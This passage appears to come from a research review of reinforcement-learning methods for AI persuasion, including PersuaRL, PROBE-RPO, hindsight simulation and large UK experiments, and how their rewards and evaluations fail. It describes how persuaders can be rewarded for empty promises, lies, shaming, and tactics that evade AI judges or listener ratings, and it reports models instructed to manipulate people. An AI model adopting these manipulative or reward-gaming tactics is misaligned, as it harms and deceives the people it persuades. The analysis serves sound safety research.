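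The customer in PersuaRL also can't react to what the system writes, because the system trains on fixed dialogues, most of them drafted by GPT-4o and then checked by people. Annotators with experience of insurance dialogues gave one version 4.36 out of 5 for persuasive effectiveness, compared with 2.46 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. But they were rating transcripts rather than deciding whether to buy a policy.

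The design does have one safety advantage. The rewards affect only which of 16 combinations of the four models the selector uses, while the model that writes the replies learns from reference answers. The system therefore has much less opportunity to learn lies that increase its reward than in the Old Bailey experiments, where the reward directly shaped the prosecutor's words.

### A penalty for changing one's mind

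In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, a language model plays a potential donor to Save the Children and responds to the persuader. After each exchange, a small network estimates 81 numbers that describe the donor. These numbers are based on the personality traits, moral values and other attributes that people reported in a collection of 1,017 real fundraising conversations. The persuader uses the estimate and the conversation so far to choose among 27 strategies, such as a logical appeal or praise. It then usually sends a suitable line from one of the real conversations.

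Variants that used the estimate generally earned higher predicted rewards. However, a person's personality hardly changes between messages, so changes in the estimate mostly reflect the system revising its guess. The estimate also isn't quite a measure of receptivity, because a conscientious person may be open to a request in the morning and too tired to consider it at night. It could also help a persuader pick out people who find it hard to refuse, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to single out gullible users.

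The reward weights agreement, donations and changes of mind as follows:

$$r = 0.4\,r_{\text{agree}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{donate}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{change}}$$

"Changing one's mind" covers people who agreed to donate but gave nothing, and also people who gave without having agreed. If each part runs from 0 to 1 and a gift of $2 counts as 1, the possible results are:

| What the listener does | Reward |
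|---|---|
| Agrees and gives $2 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Agrees and gives nothing | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Declines and gives nothing | 0 |
| Declines, then gives $2 anyway | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |

With these weights, the persuader still earns a higher reward for extracting an empty promise than for accepting an honest refusal. Reversing this would require a penalty weight above 0.4. The penalty also halves the persuader's reward when someone declines, thinks it over and decides to give, which is arguably the best kind of persuasion.

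The penalty is a poor measure of lasting effect for other reasons too. In the original conversations, people donated from the $2 they earned for taking part, so probably only minutes passed between promise and gift. A persuader can also reduce retractions in very different ways, by asking only people who really want to give or by making everyone else too embarrassed to back out.

The evidence that the penalty works is also weak. The researchers used small models to predict each part of the reward from the dialogue and didn't observe whether simulated donors paid, so the reported fall in retractions is only a predicted one. The model that predicted changes of mind explained only about 6% of the variation in the real data, and the one that predicted agreement explained about 1.5%, which was not significantly better than chance.

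### Three questions after every turn

PROBE-RPO, a method described in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, reads the listener's state from the model that plays the listener, whereas *PersuaRL* and the fundraiser estimate it from outside.

Each conversation begins with a profile of the listener that the persuader can't see. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer wants Marcus Webb, the head of critical care, to replace a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. She doesn't know he is afraid that a change will reopen a review of two complications on his unit. Her strongest argument is that the hospital's administration needs the change, but given his profile, it is the one most likely to harden his position. Other profiles describe people who see a proposal as a threat to their identity, who dislike any pressure, or who are torn.

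The persuader sends a message and the listener replies. The program then makes a copy of the conversation, adds a yes/no question to the copy, and reads how likely the listener model is to answer "yes" or "no". It does this for three questions:

- Has the persuader understood what really worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than I was before?

The program then discards the copies, so the questions never become part of the conversation. For question k after turn t, the score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and the average of the three scores is the listener's "belief", B:

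$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}, \qquad B_t = \frac{s_{t,1} + s_{t,2} + s_{t,3}}{3}$$

The process reward for the turn is half the change in belief:

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

Suppose a persuader talks to a smoker for three turns. It asks what she dislikes about smoking, then pushes her to name a quit date, and finally goes back to her own reasons for wanting to stop.

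| After turn | Understood | Persuasive | More open | Belief | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | |
| 1. Open question | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 | +0.10 |
| 2. Quit date | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.05 |
| 3. Her own reasons | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.65 |

The rewards add up to 0.70. The beliefs in between cancel out, which leaves half the difference between the last belief and the first:

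$$\frac{B_3 - B_0}{2} = \frac{0.5 - (-0.9)}{2} = 0.70$$

If the reward were the level of belief rather than the change in it, the persuader could keep the smoker chatting at +0.5 and earn another 0.5 every turn. It would also earn more from people who were already keen. When the reward is the change in belief, extra turns earn nothing unless the smoker's belief moves further.

The sum also shows that PROBE-RPO is closer to an ordinary reward for belief shift than it looks. Over a whole conversation, it rewards how far the listener's belief moved, and the three questions only divide that reward between turns. This division lets training discourage the badly timed quit date without discouraging the good question before it. But each turn also gets credit for the changes that follow it, so a persuader can still learn the kind of multi-step set-up that MONA was designed to prevent.

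A persuader could raise belief without ever asking for a decision, so the researchers add a score for the outcome. Full acceptance earns 3 points, acceptance with a condition earns 1, no decision costs 1 and rejection costs 3. An AI judge adds or subtracts up to 2 points for how well the persuader asked about concerns and adapted to resistance. The total is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

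where λ sets the weight of the process reward.

### More decisions, not fewer refusals

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights against a larger Qwen listener, then tested it in 120 new scenarios.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, not trained for the task | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
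| Process reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Both (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

Adding the process reward to the outcome reward raised full acceptance from 35.8% to 52.5%. Rejections also rose, and the main change was that far fewer listeners ended the conversation undecided. This is a success for the persuader, but the benefit to the listener is less clear because "no decision" includes people who say they need time to think. A smoker considering a drug with side effects might be wise to say that, but the persuader would lose a point for it.

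The trained model opened with a question about the listener's concerns in about 80% of conversations and later moved on to detailed plans and requests for commitment. This is roughly what MIBot's clinicians wanted, but the reward may not be the only cause, because every persuader was already prompted to ask about concerns before arguing.

The rate of full acceptance varied widely with the weight of the process reward. At weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the best versions achieved full acceptance in 35.8%, 52.5% and 30.0% of scenarios, but these versions came from different points in training. When all three models had trained for 60 steps, the rates were 21.7%, 52.5% and 25.0%, so a weight of 0.5 did best in both comparisons. However, the researchers trained only one model at each weight, and chance can easily shift such results by several points.

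Without a process reward, all four attempts got the same outcome score in 21% of groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. A process reward weight of 1 was too high. Listeners finished with the same average belief as at a weight of 0.5 (+0.67), but far fewer of them fully accepted. The process reward barely distinguished full acceptance from conditional acceptance, averaging 0.479 for the first and 0.461 for the second, whereas their outcome scores differ by 2 points.

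The two rewards also favoured different behaviour. Spelling out who would do what, and when, was most strongly associated with full acceptance but was worst for the process reward. Asking about the listener's concerns was best for the process reward but had no significant association with acceptance. At least for this simulated listener, feeling understood is evidently different from making a commitment, so a developer has to choose how much to reward each.

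A developer couldn't have found the right weight from the training scores, because a weight of 1 did best in training but worst in the new scenarios.

### What the three questions miss

Only one of the three questions is about openness to the proposal. None is about whether the listener is in a fit state to consider it, whether she feels pressured, or whether quitting smoking this way would be good for her. "Yes" is the answer that favours the persuader on all three questions, and an exhausted smoker who has stopped arguing might give it each time, as might one who believes the false alarm about brain damage.

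The researchers' formula allows for a question with a negative sign, and they suggest using one about felt pressure, though they haven't tried it. It would help, but a single question would be too weak. In the example above, suppose the persuader had produced the same three final scores by shaming the smoker, and her score for feeling pressured had gone from −0.9 to +0.7. The other three scores rose by an average of 1.4 each, so the total reward would be

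$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3(1.4) - 1.6}{4} = 0.325$$

This is less than half the original 0.70, but shaming her is still rewarded. Even if all four scores rose by the maximum, from −1 to +1, the reward would be 0.5. To stop rewarding pressure, a developer would have to give that question much more weight than the others or treat it as a constraint, for example by discarding any conversation in which the listener felt pressured.

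A question about welfare would be harder to design. A simulated smoker has no health to improve and no future in which to feel regret, so the model's answer could only be a guess, based on the conversation so far, about how things would turn out.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

One way to improve that guess is to simulate the consequences of a reply before asking for feedback, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 as reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). When people rate a reply straight after reading it, a chatbot can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. In RLHS, a model first generates what might plausibly happen next, and the rating comes afterwards.

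Insurance is a good case for this. A driver asks whether a policy covers flood damage, which it doesn't. If the chatbot says yes, she is delighted and rates it 9 out of 10. If it tells the truth, she gives it 7. Now suppose the simulation continues for a year. If her car floods and the insurer refuses to pay, she lowers the rating for the lie to 1. If there is no flood, she never finds out and it stays at 9. When floods occur in a share p of the simulated futures, the lie earns less than the truth only if

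$$9 - 8p < 7 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If the simulation is realistic, floods will be much rarer than that and the lie will still earn the higher reward. A developer could make floods artificially common, or show the driver the policy's actual terms before she gives her rating. Showing her the terms would make hindsight much like the earlier test of endorsement.

MONA hides the consequences from the overseer so that the persuader can't gain by engineering them. Hindsight reveals the consequences, which prevents the persuader from gaining by misdescribing them. Each method leaves open the problem that the other addresses. For example, if the person giving the hindsight rating has spent a simulated year talking to the chatbot, the chatbot may have changed what she wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

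The simulated consequences also have to be accurate. A simulator can look up in an insurance policy whether a flood claim succeeds, but no document establishes whether a smoker who was frightened into quitting will relapse or trust her doctor less. The simulator would have to invent the answer, and training would then reward whichever style of persuasion its model associates with success. Simulated hindsight can therefore reveal broken promises, but it can't replace following real people to measure how long an effect lasts.

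### How well models imitate listeners

PROBE-RPO's success rate varied widely with the model playing the listener. On a subset of 60 scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52% of the time from its usual Qwen listener, 75% from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% from Claude Haiku 4.5. It beat the other persuaders with all three listeners, which suggests that it hadn't just learned the quirks of one model. Which people were hardest to persuade also depended on the model. The persuader succeeded least often with ambivalent people when Qwen played them (12.5%), and with people whose identity was under threat when Claude Haiku 4.5 did (30%).

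Unlike the experiments above, which compare models with one another, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. In the study, 1,035 people talked to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Four language models then read each conversation and the person's starting belief, and predicted the final belief.

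The correlations between predicted and real shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. These are well above chance, but even the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Guessing the average shift for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the real shifts. The models' typical errors ranged from 20.0 to 21.9 points. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores made little difference overall, which is discouraging for systems that rely on detailed profiles.

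Shen and colleagues also ran several existing tests for manipulation on the same conversations, and hardly any of the results correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. In the Old Bailey simulations, however, false information was among the strategies most strongly associated with belief shift. The settings differ a lot, and a chatbot giving advice has less scope to invent evidence such as a confession. Still, simulated listeners may exaggerate how well manipulation works. If they do, training on them would teach persuaders to manipulate more than training on real conversations would.

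*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested a task closer to playing the listener than to predicting a shift from a transcript. Six models simulated each of 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics, using a description of the person's demographics and personality. When the models were given the person's actual starting opinion, five of the six had no overall bias in either direction. When they had to generate the starting opinion, they did not produce realistic changes. All six changed their opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and they failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

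The failure to rank the comments is the most serious problem for training. GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, so it doesn't matter if a simulated listener is consistently too easy or too hard to persuade. If the four attempts with the smoker had earned 3, 3, 7 and 7 instead of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the advantages would still have been −1, −1, +1 and +1. But if the simulated smoker prefers the lecture and a real one prefers the open questions, training makes the persuader worse.

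The size of the belief shifts matters once the developer subtracts a penalty for misconduct from the reward. If simulated listeners change their beliefs twice as much as people do, a fixed penalty carries half its intended weight. Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) found in *Green Bots versus Red Bots* that simulated political personas exaggerated belief shifts compared with people, varied too little within each political group and fell back on stereotypes. The models that read Reddit comments made shifts that were too small, so no single correction would suit every simulator.

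According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models and people agree on the strongest cues in an argument, but models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. A persuader trained on these models might learn to cite too many credentials, real or invented. Its developer might also conclude that a fear appeal was harmless because it had little effect on the simulated listener.

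The choice of simulated listener can change which persuader looks best. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tracked the beliefs of 171 people turn by turn and used the results to build a listener with an explicit model of how its beliefs are connected. A naive persuader swayed an ordinary language model playing the listener too easily, with a shift of +0.076, compared with −0.069 for the structured listener. Several leading models also ranked differently as persuaders depending on the listener.

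Some evidence does support using simulated listeners. In *$\Psi$-Bench* (2026), the same persuader debated people and simulations based on their self-descriptions. An AI judge gave the persuader similar scores, for example 7.85 with people and 7.50 with the simulations. This suggests that the two sets of conversations read similarly, but the judge was rating the persuader's performance, and similar averages can hide large differences between individuals. El and Zou's result is more direct evidence because real shoppers also preferred the product descriptions that had persuaded simulated shoppers, though by only a few points.

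Simulated listeners are good enough to find some persuasive techniques and expose some bad incentives, but a developer shouldn't assume that people would like the same reply best. The easiest check is to have people rank a sample of competing replies and compare their ranking with that of the simulated listeners.

Checking PROBE-RPO's questions on people would be harder because they would remember being asked. The program can ask a simulated smoker whether she is warming to the idea and then delete the question. If it asked a real smoker whether she felt pressured, she might well start to wonder why.

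## Randomised experiments on people's immediate responses

Researchers can avoid making people suspicious mid-conversation by asking for their opinions only before and after it. If they also randomly assign people to talk to the persuader or do something else, they can work out how much of the change in opinion the persuader caused. The MIBot study of smokers had no comparison group. The largest experiments with one are about politics, and one of these tested a reward for belief shift on real people.

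### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a language model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in this group minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

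The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted how far a person's belief would shift given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. Unlike GRPO, this method leaves the persuader's weights unchanged.

The reward model added 2.32 points to the baseline effect of 7.3 for two open Llama models. It made the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gained only 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were more alike, so choosing between them made less difference. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000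 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain.

The reward model also reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89 points. These figures come from an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals.

A loss of 2.22 points is small compared with the surge in fabrications in the Old Bailey simulations. One likely reason is that picking the best of 12 replies is a gentle kind of optimisation. The persuader can send a reply y only if y is among the 12 candidates, so

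$$P_{\text{best of 12}}(y) \le 12\,\pi(y)$$

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y in a single attempt. A lie that the model would tell once in 10,000 replies can therefore appear at most 12 times in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each round starts from the model that the last round produced. A developer who used the same reward model for GRPO might see a much larger loss of accuracy, but the experiments didn't test this.

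Other ways of making the models persuasive reduced their accuracy more. The team tested eight prompting strategies, and the most persuasive was to tell the model to provide facts and evidence. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for asking the model to be as persuasive as it could. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

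The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personal data would have an effect of 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and nearly seven of them (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the team told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If the by-product explanation is right, a penalty for inaccuracy might reduce persuasiveness only slightly where there are plenty of true things to say. It would reduce it more where there is little real evidence, as in some of the Old Bailey trials.

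### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Campaigners usually want people to do something, such as vote or give money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. Across two studies, 14,779 adults in the UK talked to an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or had a neutral chat. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

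However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from so few conditions. For the eight strategies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship can't be ruled out.

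Of the strategies tested, giving people information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. People in the first study also reported how much they had learned from the conversation. Across conditions, the average answer correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing.

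A likely explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among those who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Two invented listeners show what this means for a reward:

| Listener | Agreement | Signs? | Reward for belief shift | Reward for signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 30 → 45 | No | 15 | 0 |
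| Supporter | 90 → 90 | Yes | 0 | 1 |

A persuader trained on belief shift gets no reward for its conversation with the supporter, so it won't learn what made her sign, while one trained on signatures gets no reward for making the opponent reconsider. Similarly, rewarding a chatbot for increasing readiness to quit smoking might not teach it how to get smokers who already want to quit to book an appointment. None of these studies trained a persuader on signatures, so this is a prediction based on how the prompts compared.

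Rewarding a persuader for getting people to act isn't necessarily better for the listener. Commitment escalation, which moves people from small commitments to larger ones, was one of the more effective strategies for getting signatures. Salespeople use it too, and a persuader rewarded for signatures might learn to use it on people who would rather not sign.

### AI against expert persuaders

The earlier experiments mostly compared AI systems with one another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy before and after a text conversation with an AI, with a human persuader, or with a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The software assigned partners at random, without disclosing whether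 they were human. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the *Science* experiments.

To give the human debaters a good chance, the researchers let them choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered up to £1,000 in prize money.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
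|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same study.

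The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly their speed and length of reply. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Together, the limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But a developer who worries about people being overwhelmed could cap the length of replies, which is far easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

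In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Most of the effects on opinions faded over the following months, and the effect on giving was no longer detectable.

### Listeners as judges of honesty

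In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with how far people's opinions moved. Participants also barely noticed the inaccuracies, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

This is a serious problem for any developer who hopes to use listeners' ratings as an ethical score. Suppose the developer subtracts a penalty based on how strongly the listener suspects lying. If S is that suspicion and F is the share of false claims, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, then a correlation of 0.05 means

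$$S = 0.05\,F + \text{everything else}$$

To penalise false claims as heavily as a fact-checker would, the developer would have to multiply the listener's rating by 20. That would also multiply the effect of everything else that influences the rating, including how suspicious the listener is by nature and whether she liked the persuader's tone. Only 0.25% of the variation in the penalty would reflect false claims. Over enough conversations, false claims would still raise the average penalty, but the persuader could reduce its penalty more easily by sounding trustworthy than by telling the truth.

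A reward based on whether people felt they had learned a lot would be no better. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with that feeling as accurate ones, so the reward would reinforce both.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz with ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took it while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with them, people who chatted with Claude scored 12.2 percentage points higher on questions where it argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower where it argued for the wrong one.

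Quiz takers sometimes remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After this happened, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This loss of trust depends on the listener knowing enough to spot the error, and most people can't recall the statistics relevant to a political argument.

In the quiz, people followed Claude to the right answer nearly twice as often as to the wrong one. A persuader rewarded for compliance would therefore usually earn more by telling the truth, if it could choose which side to argue. But a seller or a campaign chooses the side in advance, so the reward no longer gives the persuader an incentive to tell the truth.

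Listeners' ratings are still useful for things only the listener knows, such as whether she felt pressured. To judge accuracy, the developer needs a fact-checker who doesn't rely on the listener's impression.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

A persuader can also manipulate people without saying anything false. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version of the experiment, and in the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

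The researchers distinguished how often the model manipulates (propensity) from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). They used an AI judge to look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and turning people against another group. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one tactic when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

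The next table shows how many people switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured after starting on the opposite side.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often but persuaded hardly any more people. The difference of about 3 points isn't significant, although the data are compatible with a difference of up to 9 points. A developer who measured only how many people changed their minds would have missed the difference in tactics. This result fits Shen and colleagues' finding that tests for manipulation hardly predict how far people's beliefs move.

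The exception was supplements, where the model with manipulative instructions won over significantly more people than the goal-only model. The researchers checked for manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so manipulation may not be the reason. People found the goal-only model especially repetitive and unhelpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had.

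The link with belief change also varied by tactic. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while turning people against a group and casting doubt on their sources of information were associated with more. A reward for belief shift might therefore discourage some forms of manipulation and encourage others. But these are exploratory correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

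Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to manipulation. On policy, they gave the goal-only model an average of 3.7 out of 5 for offering "a balanced and objective perspective", although it was secretly arguing for one side. The manipulative version averaged 3.5. On supplements, participants rated the manipulative version as more helpful and more concerned with their interests than the goal-only model, so a reward based on those ratings would have favoured the manipulative version.

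An AI judge is a better option than the listener for detecting these tactics, but it has weaknesses. Google DeepMind's judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of harder cases it agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed some of these harder cases agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance would predict, and even less often with the labellers. Training would also favour the tactics the judge misses, as with the Old Bailey auditor.

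### Measuring receptivity

All these results are averages, whereas receptivity belongs to a particular person at a particular moment. Suppose a smoker's readiness to quit goes from 3 to 6 during a conversation. To know how much the conversation did, a researcher would need to know where she would have ended up without it. She can't both have the conversation and not have it, so nobody can observe this. In symbols, her individual effect is

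$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

where Y(1) is her readiness after the persuasive conversation and Y(0) is her readiness at the same moment without it. Only one of the two ever happens.

A researcher can instead estimate the average effect among people who share some trait or state x, such as tiredness. This is the conditional treatment effect:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

If chance decides who gets the persuasive conversation and who gets a neutral one, the two groups of tired smokers will be alike on average, and so will the two groups of rested ones. The effect for each kind of smoker is then the difference between the two groups' final averages. Here is an invented example:

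| Smokers | Readiness before | After a neutral chat | After persuasion | Belief shift with persuasion | Effect of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Rested | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Persuasion did three times as much for the rested smokers as for the tired ones, although the tired smokers' beliefs shifted more. Most of the tired smokers' improvement would have happened without persuasion, perhaps because sitting down for any chat made them feel better. A reward for belief shift would credit the persuader with all 2.0 points of that improvement, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the end of a night shift is a good time to approach people.

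Even a perfect experiment wouldn't show the effect on any one tired smoker. An average gain of 0.5 points could mean that everyone gained half a point, or that one person in six gained 3 points and the others gained nothing. The experiment also wouldn't show that tiredness was the cause, since tired smokers may differ from rested ones in other ways. To find out whether the chatbot should wait until morning, the researcher would have to randomise the time of the conversation.

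Such experiments need many participants. With two groups of equal size, the difference between their effects is twice as uncertain as the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many participants.

Comparing outcomes between groups isn't enough to show how receptive each group is to the AI. Akbulut and colleagues found that every outcome they measured differed between countries, but for these tests they pooled the people who had talked to the AI with those who had read the cards. Participants in India may have been more willing to sign petitions or spend their bonus whatever they had just read.

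In the *Science* experiments, personal data made the AI only slightly more persuasive. The team tried putting people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, training the persuader on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 points, on a baseline of 8.5. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalisation can help only if different people respond differently to different messages.

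People may still differ in how receptive they are. Suppose facts move rested people by 9 points and stories move them by 7, while tired people move by 3 and 2. Facts work better for both groups, so tailoring the message to the person gains nothing, even though facts move rested people three times as much as tired people. A reward model that picks the best reply for each person can't reveal this difference either, because it compares replies without measuring whether it is a good moment for any of them.

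Who counts as receptive also depends on the outcome measured. Opponents of a petition were more receptive than its supporters when researchers measured opinions, but less receptive when they measured signatures. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points, but the researchers checked and found that it didn't explain the whole pattern.

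A chatbot might try to judge receptivity from how much someone argues back, as MIBot does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments suggesting that a lack of argument can be misleading. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that took the opposite view, though some believed it was a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's opinion as fixed or not really held, so there seemed little point in trying to change it.

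Since the researchers varied only what people believed about their partner, that belief must have caused the difference in persuasion. They didn't separately control how much people argued, so it is less certain that arguing less was the reason. Still, a smoker who raises no objections to a chatbot may be keeping them to herself. Disclosure seemed to weaken persuasion in Karinshak and colleagues' vaccination study, but it may not always do so. If telling people they are dealing with an AI makes them easier to persuade, a persuader rewarded for shifting beliefs would have no incentive to hide the AI, but disclosure would also protect people less than its supporters hope.

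A large conditional effect could also come from smokers who are too exhausted to disagree. An experiment could distinguish them from receptive smokers by also randomising the quality of the argument, as the quiz did by varying which answers Claude argued for. Someone who is open and able to think would respond much more to good arguments than to bad ones. If a smoker responds equally to both, the chatbot should probably postpone the conversation.

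## Studies that follow people for weeks or months

Someone who changes her mind during a conversation may change it back within a month. To find out, researchers have to contact people again, repeat the same questions and compare the answers with those of a control group. Several recent studies of AI persuasion have done this, with results ranging from losing much of the initial effect to losing none of it.

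### How much of the effect remains

In the *Science* experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone from the comparison with expert persuaders. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated those policies again, typically ten months later.

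| Persuader | Effect right after (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the AI was still 1.5 points ahead of humans. The team hadn't preregistered this follow-up. Participants returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, so dropout probably doesn't explain the AI's lead.

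The effect on donations was less lasting. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts much longer. In one study, the effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months. If it had shrunk by the same percentage every month, about 83% would have remained after the first month, twice what the *Science* experiments found. If it had shrunk by 60% every month, as in the first month of those experiments, nothing measurable would have remained after ten. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

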